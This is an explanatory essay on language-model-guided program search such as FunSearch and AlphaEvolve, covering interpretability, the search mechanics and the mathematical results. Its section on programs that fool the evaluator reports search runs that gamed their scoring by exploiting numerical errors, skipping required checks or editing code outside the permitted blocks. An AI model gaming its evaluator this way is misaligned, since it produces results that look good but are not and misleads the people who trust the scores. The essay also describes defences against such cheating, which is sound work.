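# Language-model-guided program search as a route from neural networks to readable code

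## What would it mean for a neural network to hand its skill over to readable code?

Program search produces software automatically. A language model, which is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text, proposes programs. An automatic test, called the evaluator, runs and scores each one, and the better programs go back to the model for use in its next proposals. After many rounds, the search outputs a piece of code called the found program. Google DeepMind built the two best-known systems of this kind, FunSearch (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025).

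Neural networks do many things well that nobody knows how to write down as instructions. A hand-over happens when a search finds code that does one of those things about as well, so the job needs only the code and not the network's weights. The code is ordinary software that often contains no neural network, runs on a cheap processor, and can be inspected by a programmer.

### Why a trained network is opaque

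A neural network takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, multiplies them by other numbers called weights, adds up the products, and passes each sum through a simple fixed function. It repeats this through many layers to produce an answer. Training sets the weights, usually by starting from random values and repeatedly adjusting each one slightly in the direction that makes the answers less wrong. The trained network's skill lies in all the weights together, so a single weight can't be read as a rule for, say, recognizing cats.

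A neural network can also have a great many weights. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a language model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the technical name for the weights and a few similar numbers. The company released them all for download in July 2026, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) put the size at 1.56 terabytes. Reading them at one number a second would take nearly 89,000 years, and the reader would still not know how the model does anything.

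In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, contrasts neural networks with ordinary software. A food delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because somebody programmed it to. When a language model summarises a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it chose one word over another, or why it sometimes makes a mistake. Amodei thinks this restricts where networks can be used. Developers cannot set firm limits on the errors a network might make, which keeps networks out of some financial and safety-critical work, and the law requires mortgage decisions to be explainable.

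Researchers in mechanistic interpretability are trying to work out what the weights do, with some success. By Amodei's account, Anthropic's team found over 30 million "features" (patterns of activity that match a concept a person would recognise) in one mid-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet. They also traced small circuits. In one, a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas activates a "Dallas" feature, which triggers a "Texas" feature, which combines with "capital" to produce "Austin". But even a small model may hold a billion concepts or more. The review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (January 2025) held that many practical benefits would have to wait until researchers had solved a long list of problems. Ten months later, *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) still described a field that could dissect only toy models or small fragments of larger ones, with no accepted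 way to measure whether an explanation is faithful to the network. That seems a little severe given the Claude 3 Sonnet work, although 30 million features may be only a small fraction of the concepts in that model.

### Code, and models that write it

A program is a list of steps in a notation that people invented for their own use. When it gives a wrong answer, a programmer can run it one line at a time, find the line where a value goes wrong, change that line and try again. Changing a single weight in a neural network doesn't give the same control, because each weight affects a great many of the network's answers.

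Language models learned to write code much as they learned to write prose, by training on huge public collections of it, and they now write code routinely. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its own codebase in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. According to the headline of Ducellier (2026), *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude*, the figure had reached 90% by October.

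Machine-written code can still be hard to understand. Anthropic considers code good if it works and another engineer can understand it and build on it. The company is confident that Claude's code works, but its evidence on clarity is weaker because it rests on staff opinion, and the staff do not all agree. Many of them thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and roughly as good by the middle of 2026.

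### Author, component, or the thing replaced

A neural model can relate to a program in three different ways, which people often confuse when they talk about "AI turning into code."

A neural network can hand over its skill by writing the code itself. In FunSearch, a language model writes candidate programs during the search and is not needed once the search ends.

A neural network can be a component that the code calls every time it runs. For example, a program that counts the cars in a photograph might have twenty clear lines, one of which sends the photograph to an image-recognition network. Anybody can follow those lines, but the hard part of the job, recognizing the cars, still depends on the network's weights.

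The neural network can also be the system that the code replaces, or an alternative that the code is chosen over. Google's rule for placing computing jobs on machines in its data centres is an example of the second case. One candidate was deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network to act by trial, error and reward. According to course notes from the University of Virginia, Google instead deployed a short function from AlphaEvolve, specifically because people can interpret it.

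One model can fill two of these roles. Suppose a firm uses a language model to sort its email into invoices and everything else, and then has the same model write a filter that does the sorting. The model both writes the filter and is replaced by it, which is the most literal case of a network handing over its own skill. In other cases, different networks fill the roles. For example, a language model might write code that plays a video game, to replace a separate network trained on that game. The code does the old network's job, but nothing has passed to it from that network.

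### Three tests for a hand-over

The simplest test is whether the program found by the search runs without the network. Reading the code to see what it calls will usually settle this. However, a programmer or a language model could paste a table of ten million fitted numbers into the file and add a few lines that multiply inputs by them, and the file would still be a neural network even though it never calls one.

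Another test is whether the program performs about as well as the network, or as the best rival method where no network holds the record. For fitting items into as few bins as possible, for instance, the usual rivals are heuristics, rules that quickly give good decisions but don't guarantee the best ones. How small the gap must be depends on the use, since a one percent loss may not matter in a game but may be very expensive across a fleet of data centres. The comparison also depends on the quality of the evaluator. A program selected over thousands of rounds on one set of cases may owe some of its score to quirks of those cases, so a result on fresh cases deserves more weight.

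The last test is whether people can inspect the program. Fawzi and Romera Paredes (2023), in *FunSearch*, make this a selling point: their system favours short programs, and what comes out is code that engineers can easily examine and put to use. They built the system, so some salesmanship is to be expected, but the larger difficulty is that "inspect" covers two different achievements. Code is readable if a person can follow what each line does. It is interpretable if a person can predict what the program will do and say why it works. Here are two lines of Python that are the one without being the other:

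```
while n != 1:
    n = n // 2 if n % 2 == 0 else 3 * n + 1
```

Take a whole number. Until it reaches 1, halve it if it is even, and otherwise triple it and add one. A ten-year-old could carry this out on paper. Starting from 26, the loop reaches 1 after 10 rounds. Starting from 27, it takes 111 rounds and climbs as high as 9,232 on the way. From 28 it takes 18. Nothing on the page prepares a reader for that, and for more than eighty years after Lothar Collatz posed the question in 1937 nobody could prove that the loop always ends. Compare:

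```
if priors > 3: forecast = "arrest"
else: forecast = "no arrest"
```

A reader can tell what this code will output for any person without running it, and can see the idea behind it: people with long criminal records are more likely to be arrested again. The reader can also see what the code ignores and object to those omissions.

Length also matters, because a program of fifty thousand lines might be readable in every part and still be too big for anyone to hold in mind.

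### Why anyone wants software they can inspect

That second pair of lines is slightly adapted from the best-known argument for models that people can inspect, Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, criticizes the prediction systems that courts and hospitals use. She calls a function a black box if it is too complicated for any human to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. The common remedy was to build a second, simpler model that "explains" the first. Rudin thinks this cannot work. If the explanation matched the black box perfectly, it could replace the black box. If it does not match perfectly, it is wrong somewhere, and nobody knows where. If an explanation agrees with the original nine times in ten, a user cannot trust either.

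It is therefore better to build an interpretable model in the first place. Rudin calls the supposed trade-off between interpretability and accuracy a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful columns, such as age or number of past offences. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. An algorithm called CORELS produced a list of just three rules, which predict arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three priors. For everyone else, the list predicts no arrest. On data from Broward County, Florida, the two models had similar rates of false positives and false negatives.

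People had written rule lists of this sort by hand since the expert systems of the 1970s. CORELS finds them by search, minimising

(share of training cases it gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules).

With λ at 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it reduces error by at least one percentage point. An evaluator in a program search could penalize program length in the same way.

Rudin lists several practical benefits of readable models that programmers would expect. They are easier to debug. A neural network for reading x-rays relied on the word "portable" in the images, which identified the type of machine and had no bearing on the patient's lungs. In a project on electrical failures in New York City, the competing algorithms performed within 1% of each other on a fixed dataset, and the real gains came from reading the models, noticing what was wrong with the data and fixing it. Readable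 models can also be easier to check. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of 130-item forms will contain an error, assuming the errors are independent, while three rules about age, sex and criminal record are easy to verify. Users can also see what a readable model leaves out. COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this.

How urgent this is depends on the stakes. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which Rudin co-wrote, points out that machine learning developed through low-stakes work such as recognising handwriting and placing online advertisements, where an occasional error does little harm. In a high-stakes decision, even one false positive may be unacceptable.

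The argument has a gap, though, that matters for program search. COMPAS is not a neural network, so matching it with three rules is little evidence that code can match a deep network. Experts designed COMPAS without a standard machine-learning algorithm. It is a black box because it is secret, and Rudin says it would probably count as interpretable if its owner published it. For images, where Rudin grants that deep learning brought major gains, she claims only that some forms of interpretability can be built into the network itself. She also concedes that interpretable models take more computation and expertise to construct, and that many organisations have nobody who can do it. Rudin answers the worry that only black boxes find subtle patterns by saying that a good enough researcher might find the same patterns with a transparent model. That may be true, but in 2018 it depended on how many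 skilled people had time to look. A language model that can write and test thousands of candidate programs increases the supply of labour, whether or not it improves the odds of success.

### The ancestor: genetic programming

Automatic search for programs is much older than language models. Genetic programming, which the computer scientist John Koza pioneered, keeps a population of programs, scores each against a measure of fitness, and breeds from the better ones by swapping parts between two parents or replacing part of one program at random. Small random changes usually break code, whereas a small change to a network's weights usually changes its behaviour only a little. *Evolutionary Machine Learning and Games* (2023) also notes that mutating code character by character makes the number of possible edits explode. In *Evolution through Large Models*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022)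 replaced the random edits with those of a language model trained on changes human programmers had made to their files. They tested both methods on a short function that adds four bits and returns the remainder after division by two, introducing up to five bugs and allowing a single edit to fix them. Random mutation did exponentially worse with each extra bug, and with all five it failed in every one of 100,000 attempts. The language model could fix all five at once, though with 300 million parameters it was tiny by present standards. Their main experiment started from one mediocre hand-written example and produced hundreds of thousands of working programs, each defining a walking robot for a simulated two-dimensional world that the model had not seen in training. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which describes AlphaEvolve's work on mathematical problems, still uses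 the older terms, saying that the language model "mutates" programs and calling the evaluator a "fitness function".

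## How does a language model search for programs?

A person starts a FunSearch run by writing two pieces of code, an evaluator and a skeleton. The skeleton is the fixed part of a program, with a gap for the function being searched for. The paper that introduced FunSearch, *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023), illustrates this setup with a packing problem.

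In online bin packing, items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and each has to go into a bin before the size of the next is known. The goal is to use few bins. The skeleton records how much room each bin has left, calls a function named `heuristic` that gives every bin a priority, and puts the item into the bin with the highest priority. Only `heuristic` changes during the search. The evaluator runs the complete program on a set of test sequences of items and scores it by the number of bins it uses.

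A fixed skeleton rules out some programs that might have been good. The researchers accept this because the model then only has to write the one decision that is hard to get right, and is less likely to break the rest of the program. When they removed the skeleton in a test, results fell sharply.

One reason to search for a program that builds an answer, rather than for the answer itself, is that structured answers often have short descriptions. For example, a set of vectors in the FunSearch paper has more than 200,000 members, and a few lines of code generate all of them. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* adds that ordinary searches get stuck on messy, mediocre answers. Many of these may have no short program, so a search through programs tends to avoid them. Because the search already favors answers with short programs, there is some hope of readable output even before FunSearch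 applies any explicit preference for short code.

### From prompt to stored program

FunSearch keeps every working program in a database. To make a prompt, it picks two of them, puts the lower-scoring one first, and renames them `heuristic_v0` and `heuristic_v1`. It then adds the opening line of an empty function, `heuristic_v2`, and the language model writes the rest. This is called "best-shot prompting". Two examples worked better than one, and adding more brought diminishing returns.

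The search used Codey, a Google model for writing code, with its weights fixed. The researchers chose a fast model over a better one because the search needed about a million samples. They think it helped by supplying many varied, grammatical programs, a few of which contained an interesting idea, and not by understanding much about the problems.

FunSearch runs each new program in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no internet connection, a cap on memory and a time limit. The time limit was 30 seconds for one mathematical problem and 300 seconds for bin packing. FunSearch discards programs that crash, run too long or give an invalid answer. It also discards any program that calls one of the earlier versions in its prompt, since that would only be a wrapper around old code. It stores the rest in the database with their scores.

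A search typically runs 15 copies of the model and about 150 copies of the evaluator at once. The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* puts the cost of a two-day run of two million programs at $800 to $1,400.

### Which programs the model sees next

FunSearch has several mechanisms that help keep the search from getting stuck on variations of one idea, which would soon happen if it always showed the model its two best programs.

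The database consists of ten populations, or islands, each of which begins with a copy of the person's starting program. Each prompt uses programs from a single island, and the results return to that island. Every four hours, FunSearch wipes the five islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each with the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island. An island can fill up with decent programs that no small change improves, and the resets clear out such islands while the promising ones continue.

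Within an island, FunSearch groups together programs that get identical scores on every test. This keeps a hundred rewordings of one idea from crowding out the others. It picks a group first, with probability

P(group i) = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T)

where sᵢ is the group's score, for example its average over the tests. T is a "temperature" that sets how strongly the choice favours high scores, and it changes as the island grows:

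T = T₀ × (1 − (n mod N) / N)

Here n is the number of programs on the island, T₀ is 0.1 and N is 30,000. The temperature starts at 0.1, falls almost to zero as the island nears 30,000 programs, and then jumps back to 0.1. At 0.1 the search still occasionally picks a weaker group, but near zero it picks the best group almost every time.

FunSearch then picks one program from the group, and here it favours short ones. If Lᵢ is a program's length in characters,

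ℓᵢ = (Lᵢ − L_min) / (L_max + 0.000001)

P(program i) is proportional to exp(−ℓᵢ / T_program), with T_program = 1

The formula printed in the paper uses negative lengths, so taken literally it would favour longer programs. The accompanying text makes clear that it is meant to favour shorter ones.

This preference for short programs is weak. Since ℓ never reaches 1, the shortest program in a group is at most about 2.7 times as likely to be picked as the longest. Length also never outweighs score, because every program in a group has the same scores. But the preference applies in every round, and the model reads the programs FunSearch picked before writing its next one, so short code encourages more short code. Unlike older genetic programming, the model has also learned from code that people wrote, which is another reason for its programs to look familiar.

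Short code is easier to read, other things being equal, but brevity and clarity can come apart. After FunSearch had found a function that builds one particular set of vectors, the researchers wanted to know how it worked. They ran the search again from that function with a different score:

score = (size of the set) − 0.000001 × (number of vectors that the function ranked highly but the set had to leave out)

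The researchers expected that a function describing the set more tightly, with fewer rejected candidates, would be easier to interpret. The new function was longer than the old one, but they found its pattern easier to see. So a search can aim for clarity if someone finds a numerical proxy for it.

### One round with numbers

Suppose bins hold 10 units, no item is smaller than 3, and the skeleton only offers bins with enough room, always including an empty one. The evaluator tests each program on two deliveries, A (5, 4, 5, 6) and B (6, 7, 3, 4). Each adds up to 20, so the best possible packing uses two bins. A program scores 0 on a delivery if it uses two bins, −0.5 if it uses three and −1 if it uses four, and its overall score is the average across both deliveries.

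One island holds three kinds of program. The starting program gives every bin the same priority, and the skeleton breaks ties by choosing the oldest bin. The second, "best fit", chooses the bin that would have the least space left over. The third reverses the sign of best fit's priority by mistake, so it always chooses the emptiest bin and opens a new one for every item.

| Rule | Bins used on A | Bins used on B | Score | Chance of first pick at T = 0.1 |
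|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best fit | 3 | 2 | −0.25 | 92.4% |
| Oldest bin with room | 3 | 3 | −0.5 | 7.6% |
| Emptiest bin | 4 | 4 | −1 | 0.05% |

Best fit goes wrong immediately on delivery A. It puts the 4 in with the 5, leaving a gap of 1 that nothing can fill, and then the next 5 and the 6 each need a new bin.

Suppose FunSearch picks the best-fit group and the oldest-bin group. The best-fit group contains two programs, 40 and 120 characters long. Their ℓ values of 0 and 0.67 give weights of 1 and 0.51, so the shorter one has a 66% chance of being chosen. The prompt shows the oldest-bin rule as version 0 and best fit as version 1. The model then writes four candidates for version 2, because FunSearch requests four per prompt.

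The first has a syntax error, and FunSearch throws it away. Another calls `heuristic_v1` and goes the same way. A third turns out to be best fit with new variable names, so it joins the existing group. The last is this:

```
def heuristic(item, room):
    gap = room - item
    if gap == 0: return 100
    if gap < 3: return -100
    return -gap
```

The rule gives top priority to a perfect fit and the lowest to a placement that leaves a gap of 1 or 2, which no item could fill. Otherwise it behaves like best fit. On delivery A, it puts the first 5 and the 4 in separate bins, then the second 5 completes one bin and the 6 completes the other. It uses two bins on B as well, so it scores 0 and starts a new group. At a temperature of 0.1, FunSearch has a 92% chance of picking that group first for the next prompt. If the island already held 15,000 programs, the temperature would be 0.05 and the chance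 99.3%.

The real heuristics that FunSearch found for bin packing often work on the same principle, using a nearly full bin only when the fit is tight. The toy rule opens two bins where one would do if the delivery is just a 5 and then a 4. Neither test delivery is that short, so the evaluator gives the rule a perfect score. To reduce the risk of missing such weaknesses, the FunSearch researchers evolved their heuristic on deliveries of 120 items, chose among the results using deliveries of 250, and then ran the winner on standard benchmarks.

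### What AlphaEvolve changed

AlphaEvolve has the same basic loop with most of the limits relaxed. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, the white paper that introduced the system, compare the two:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code that changes | one function, up to 10–20 lines | a whole file, up to hundreds of lines |
| Programming language | Python | any |
| Time to test a program | up to 20 minutes on one processor | hours, in parallel, on accelerators |
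| Samples from the model | millions | thousands |
| Choice of model | small; larger ones brought no benefit | benefits from the best available |
| Prompt | earlier programs only | long context and feedback |
| Scores | one | several at once |

Long tests are practical because the search needs fewer samples than before. Novikov and colleagues think it feasible to spend about 100 compute-hours testing a single program. At that rate, a million programs would take more than 11,000 years of computing, while a thousand would take about 11 years, which a data centre can spread over many machines.

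The user adds special comments to mark the parts of the code that may change, and the rest is the skeleton. The model usually replies with a list of edits. Each edit quotes a passage from the current program exactly and gives its replacement, so the model can change a few scattered lines of a long file without copying the rest. In one example, a single reply adds layers to an image classifier and replaces the method that trains it.

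AlphaEvolve's prompts show several earlier programs with their scores, and the user can add instructions, equations or whole research papers. The model can also write advice for its own prompts, and AlphaEvolve evolves this advice in a separate database. AlphaEvolve uses two Gemini models, a fast one to produce many ideas and a stronger one to produce occasional better ones. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* reports that runs using only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that included cheap ones, perhaps because weaker models add variety.

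Each new program is first tested on small or easy cases, and only programs that do well enough go on to harder ones. AlphaEvolve can also optimize for several scores at once, which often improves results even for a user who cares about only one of them. Novikov and colleagues suspect this happens because programs that excel at different things have different structures, so the model sees a wider range of ideas. The database combines islands with an approach inspired by MAP-elites, an algorithm that sorts candidates by their characteristics and keeps the best of each kind.

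FunSearch slightly favors short code whenever it selects programs, and a program of 10 or 20 lines can only be so confusing. In AlphaEvolve, a preference for simplicity is optional. The user can have a separate language model grade each program for simplicity, and AlphaEvolve adds the grade to the other scores or rejects programs that fall short. AlphaEvolve's programs can run to hundreds of lines, so their readability depends much more on whether the user asked for simplicity and on how the grading model judges it.

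The kind of program the user asks for also matters. It can be a constructor, which builds the desired object directly from a rule, or a search heuristic, which looks for the object within a time limit, such as 100 or 1,000 seconds. Each new search heuristic starts from the best object found so far and tries to improve it. This uses the model efficiently, because one slow reply can start millions of trials that each take little compute. Novikov and colleagues suggest constructors for problems with highly symmetric solutions and search heuristics for the rest.

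Search heuristics are the worse choice for producing readable code. The final object often comes from a chain of specialised heuristics, some suited to large early gains and others to fine adjustments, and the result may be a table of numbers. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* acknowledges that people cannot easily interpret the programs from this "search mode". Its "generalizer mode" scores a program on many sizes of the same problem, so only rules that work across sizes score well. Oddly, these programs generalised better when AlphaEvolve saw only the best solutions for small sizes than when it saw more data.

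Every Google Cloud customer has been able to use AlphaEvolve since July 2026, according to *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems* (Beyer, 2026). The customer supplies a working algorithm and a set of goals, and Google promises human-readable code in return.

### Letting an agent run the search

In both FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, the language model only responds to prompts. Ordinary code that people wrote in advance determines which old programs go into the prompts and when to test the new ones. Other researchers have changed nearly every part of this design.

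Some systems changed what passes from one round to the next, and *GoalEvolve* (2026) summarises several of them. EoH evolves ideas in plain language alongside the code. ReEvo compares pairs of programs and turns the differences in their performance into written reflections for later rounds. LLaMEA keeps a single program and feeds its score and error messages back to the model. ShinkaEvolve, which aims to need fewer samples, filters out proposals that are not new enough and adjusts which language model it uses during the search.

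*AgentDiscover* (2026) describes two systems, ThetaEvolve and TTT-Discover, that also update the language model's weights during the search. The resulting program can still run without the model, but some of what was learned during the search is now stored in the model's weights.

Some systems use a simpler loop. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) describes a single Python script that calls the model once per round and keeps the best program so far, with no islands or database of programs. The script broke ten circle-packing records for $28. We need comparisons with simpler methods to tell where a search's skill comes from and how much machinery, such as islands and databases, it needs.

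By 2026 many researchers had replaced the single reply with a coding agent, a language model that can open files, run commands and respond to the results over many steps. Their systems differ in how much control the agent has. In Vesper, a fixed island rule chooses the parent program, and then an agent, which can consult the database, writes the new one. In CORAL, long-running agents can see every earlier attempt and choose their own starting points, but they cannot see the code that grades them. ReASearch has no outside controller, and a single agent decides what to test. *AlgoEvolve* (2026) likewise lets the agent choose at each step whether to inspect the code, diagnose a problem, make an edit or run a test. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) returns to islands, assigning them to persistent agents, and good programs occasionally migrate between them.

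An agent has the advantage that it can experiment between formal tests. In the packing example, the model can learn from a score of −0.25 only that best fit wastes bins. An agent could print the bins, see the gap of 1, and know why. The evidence that this helps is encouraging but thin. According to *AgenticEvolve*, a system named AHD Agent came one to two percentage points closer to the best possible results when it had two read-only diagnostic tools. In the CORAL experiments, agents that checked their work locally also improved more, but the experiments did not test agents that couldn't run code, so the checking may not be the cause.

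Fixed loops waste effort. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) traces 121 runs from four systems that use them, containing 10,672 different programs. In nearly all of the runs, the model put back code it had deleted earlier. This is unsurprising if each prompt shows only a small part of the history, and it is a reason to show the model more of it.

*EvoMaestro* (2026) adds an interface that lets an expert follow and steer a run in progress. Most systems give users little to see or do between starting a run and reading the result.

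### Tasks that a computer cannot mark

All of these systems need a computer to score the candidate programs. According to *EvoMaestro*, the solution must be a program that a computer can run, and the computer must be able to run it safely to calculate a reliable enough measure of its quality. Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that need manual experiments for this reason. For example, a search through thousands of soup recipes would require thousands of tastings.

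The search also works much better when the score shows how close a program has come. The 2023 FunSearch paper lists three requirements: a quick evaluator, a graded score, and a skeleton with one isolated part to improve. AlphaEvolve has since loosened the requirements for speed and a single isolated part, but the need for a graded score has been harder to remove. The FunSearch researchers set aside theorem proving because they could not see how to give partial credit for an unfinished proof. By contrast, if the task is to satisfy as many conditions on a list as possible, the number satisfied can serve as the score.

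When a score doesn't reflect partial progress, a person can sometimes design one that does. One problem in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* asks for an arrangement of cylinders in which every pair touches. If the score is the number of touching pairs, a pair that almost touches adds no more to it than a pair that is far apart. A score based on the distances between cylinders improves with each small step in the right direction, and using it made the search faster and more successful. AlphaEvolve works best with smooth scores like this and sometimes struggles without one.

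### Programs that fool the evaluator

A search that tests thousands of programs against one evaluator can also find programs that score well by exploiting the evaluator's mistakes. Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner saw this repeatedly when they ran AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems, and they call it a "cheating phenomenon". AlphaEvolve still slightly improved on the best known result in 23 cases and equalled it in 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). The clearest case of cheating came in the first problem the four researchers tried.

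That problem concerns a function and a copy of it shifted sideways by some distance between 0 and 1. The task is to find a function whose overlap with its copy stays large, relative to the function's size, for every such shift. The evaluator estimated the area of the overlap numerically. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and every time it eventually found a highly irregular one that exploited errors in the estimate and received an impossibly high score. The mathematicians now recommend allowing only step functions with steps of a fixed width, whose overlaps a computer can calculate exactly.

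Other loopholes in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* are similar. If a problem requires a function to be positive everywhere but the evaluator checks only a finite list of points, the function can dip below zero between them. Where a setup relied on answers from a cheap language model, the search could exploit the unreliable answers. Tao's blog post on math discovery at scale (November 2025) adds a geometric example, polygons in which each corner is the same distance from four other corners. The first evaluator accepted distances that were only approximately equal, so polygons with corners crowded almost on top of one another could pass without solving the problem.

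One answer is an exact evaluator, but it takes longer to run. For a problem about where a function last changes sign, the mathematicians compared a fast evaluator that used rounded decimals, whose errors programs could exploit, with a slower, more reliable one that used exact fractions. With a slower evaluator, the search can test fewer programs for the same money.

Programs found for engineering problems can also exploit flaws in the evaluator. A language model stores information about the text it has read in a KV cache, and when space is short a policy decides which entries to keep. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for such policies using OpenEvolve, an open-source program in the style of AlphaEvolve. The evaluator didn't check whether the list of entries a program returned fit in the available space, and the search found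 a program that in effect skipped the job of choosing entries. The researchers added a length check, repaired the two affected programs and reran the test. Later, another run produced a second hack at round 1,264, so they discarded that program and reported the one from round 1,073. They attribute both failures partly to OpenEvolve, which does not stop the model from editing code outside the marked blocks and whose standard prompt doesn't mention the marks.

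The selection rule makes a single cheat much more damaging. In the packing example, if the model could rewrite the packing routine as well as `heuristic`, and the evaluator counted bins without checking whether they overflow, a program could put all 20 units into one bin. It would score +0.5 on the same scale. Under FunSearch's formula at a temperature of 0.1, that program would have a 99.3% chance of being picked first for the next prompt, compared with 92% for the legitimate winner before the cheat appeared. Nearly every prompt on that island would then include the cheat as the example to improve on. FunSearch's narrow gap prevents this particular trick, because a function that only ranks bins with enough room cannot overfill one. Letting the model edit whole files removes that protection.

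The Vesper researchers, in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026), address this with a second agent, which reads the code of each program that passes the evaluator and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. Programs that it flags can't become parents. The agent may misjudge a program, and it adds another neural network to the process.

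Other teams prevent the model from changing the evaluator. In *Scattering Amplitudes as Programs* (2026), a search for code in particle physics, a coding agent can freely edit and repair a program but can't change the files that contain the evaluator. *Progress over Points* (2025) describes a contest to train a neural network quickly. To stop a program from altering its test data or error measure, the test environment resets the data settings and substitutes its own error measure on every run. This also blocks legitimate improvements to the error measure, a limitation the researchers accept. Where a system may revise the evaluator, *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) recommends testing each revision on an independent set of cases, so that scores can't rise merely because the evaluator became more lenient.

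Cheats are easier to catch when the program is readable, just as Rudin's readable models are easier to debug. The KV cache researchers could print the offending change and point to what was wrong with it, and Vesper's second agent relies on being able to read the program.

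## What has program search found in mathematics?

Mathematics suits program search because many open problems call for an object that is hard to find but that a computer can check quickly, such as a list of points with a certain property. If the search evolves a constructor, the code can show why the object looks the way it does, whereas the code of an evolved search heuristic only describes how to look for the object.

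### A cap set with 512 members

FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets. A cap set is a collection of vectors, each a list of 0s, 1s and 2s, in which no three lie on a line. Addition wraps around, so 2 + 1 = 0, and three different vectors lie on a line exactly when they add up to zero in every position. In two dimensions, (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set, and adding any of the other five vectors would put three on a line. For example, (2,2), (0,0) and (1,1) add up to (3,3), which equals (0,0).

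Mathematicians know the size of the largest cap set only up to six dimensions, where it is 112. The eight-dimensional space has 6,561 vectors, and *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* puts the number of possibilities to search at around 3^1600.

FunSearch's skeleton starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the highest-priority vector that does not complete a line, which produces a line-free set called a cap set. The initial priority function gives every vector the same priority. If the skeleton breaks ties in numerical order, it builds the set of all vectors containing only 0s and 1s, which has 256 vectors in eight dimensions. The largest cap set previously known in eight dimensions had 496. FunSearch found one with 512, though in only four of 140 runs. The previous record relied on a complicated combination of cap sets from lower dimensions, and FunSearch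 was not given a method for combining them.

Because the result was a program, the researchers could read it. The program gives each vector a priority that depends partly on whether its entries match at mirror-image positions, such as the first and the last. The researchers simplified the function by hand into an explicit description of all 512 vectors, and found that the set shares some properties with the Hill cap, the largest possible cap set in six dimensions.

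Reading the code was more useful in a related search, which concerned how fast the largest cap sets grow with dimension. Mathematicians describe this growth with a number C, the capacity, such that the largest cap set in n dimensions has roughly Cⁿ members. They know that C is at most 2.756. To raise the lower bound, they use "admissible sets", which are recipes for combining small cap sets into large ones. FunSearch found a function that builds an admissible set in 12 dimensions, which raised the lower bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers noticed that this function handles the 12 coordinates in four groups of three. They then checked the set and found that it stays the same if one rotates the three coordinates within any group, a symmetry nobody had known about.

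The researchers ran FunSearch again, allowing only sets with the symmetry. There are far fewer of these, so FunSearch could work in 15 and 24 dimensions. One of the resulting sets has 237,984 vectors and raises the lower bound from 2.2180 to 2.2202. This increase compounds with dimension, so in 1,000 dimensions it means a cap set about 2.7 times as large. The upper bound would still allow a set about 10^94 times larger than that.

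### Multiplying 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications

AlphaEvolve's best-known mathematical result, a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices (grids of numbers) of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, came from a search heuristic. The textbook method takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Splitting a 4×4 matrix into 2×2 blocks and using his method both on the blocks and within them takes 7 × 7 = 49. The reduction grows with size, because each entry of a small matrix can stand for a block of a larger one. For large n×n matrices, Strassen's method takes about n^2.807 operations, and a method with 48 multiplications would take about n^2.792.

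Novikov and colleagues started AlphaEvolve from a standard numerical optimiser, which fills three tables with random numbers and gradually adjusts them until they describe a correct scheme for multiplying matrices. The evaluator ran each new version of the optimiser from several random starts and scored it on the fewest multiplications it reached and how often it reached that number. After 15 mutations, the optimiser looked very different from the original. An evolved optimiser found a scheme with 48 multiplications for matrices of complex numbers (numbers that may include the square root of −1).

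A programmer can follow the evolved code. It adds random noise, replaces some entries at random to encourage exploration, and penalises entries that are not whole or half numbers. The model's comments explain the purpose of each change. But these are all search techniques, and none of them explains why 48 multiplications should be enough. The scheme itself is three tables of 48 rows and 16 columns, or 2,304 numbers. A computer can verify it exactly by checking 4,096 equations, and a patient person could use it on paper, but the numbers don't explain why so few multiplications are enough either.

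Matrix multiplication is one of the few cases in mathematics where a neural network had already done the job. AlphaTensor, a 2022 system from Google DeepMind, used deep reinforcement learning to find multiplication schemes. AlphaEvolve's evolved optimiser contains no neural network, and Novikov and colleagues report that it improved on AlphaTensor's results. Across 54 matrix sizes, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaEvolve matched the best known result 38 times and improved on it 14 times. Code seems to have taken over the neural network's task of finding schemes, though the schemes themselves remain opaque. AlphaTensor still holds one record, a 4×4 scheme with 47 multiplications that works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0.

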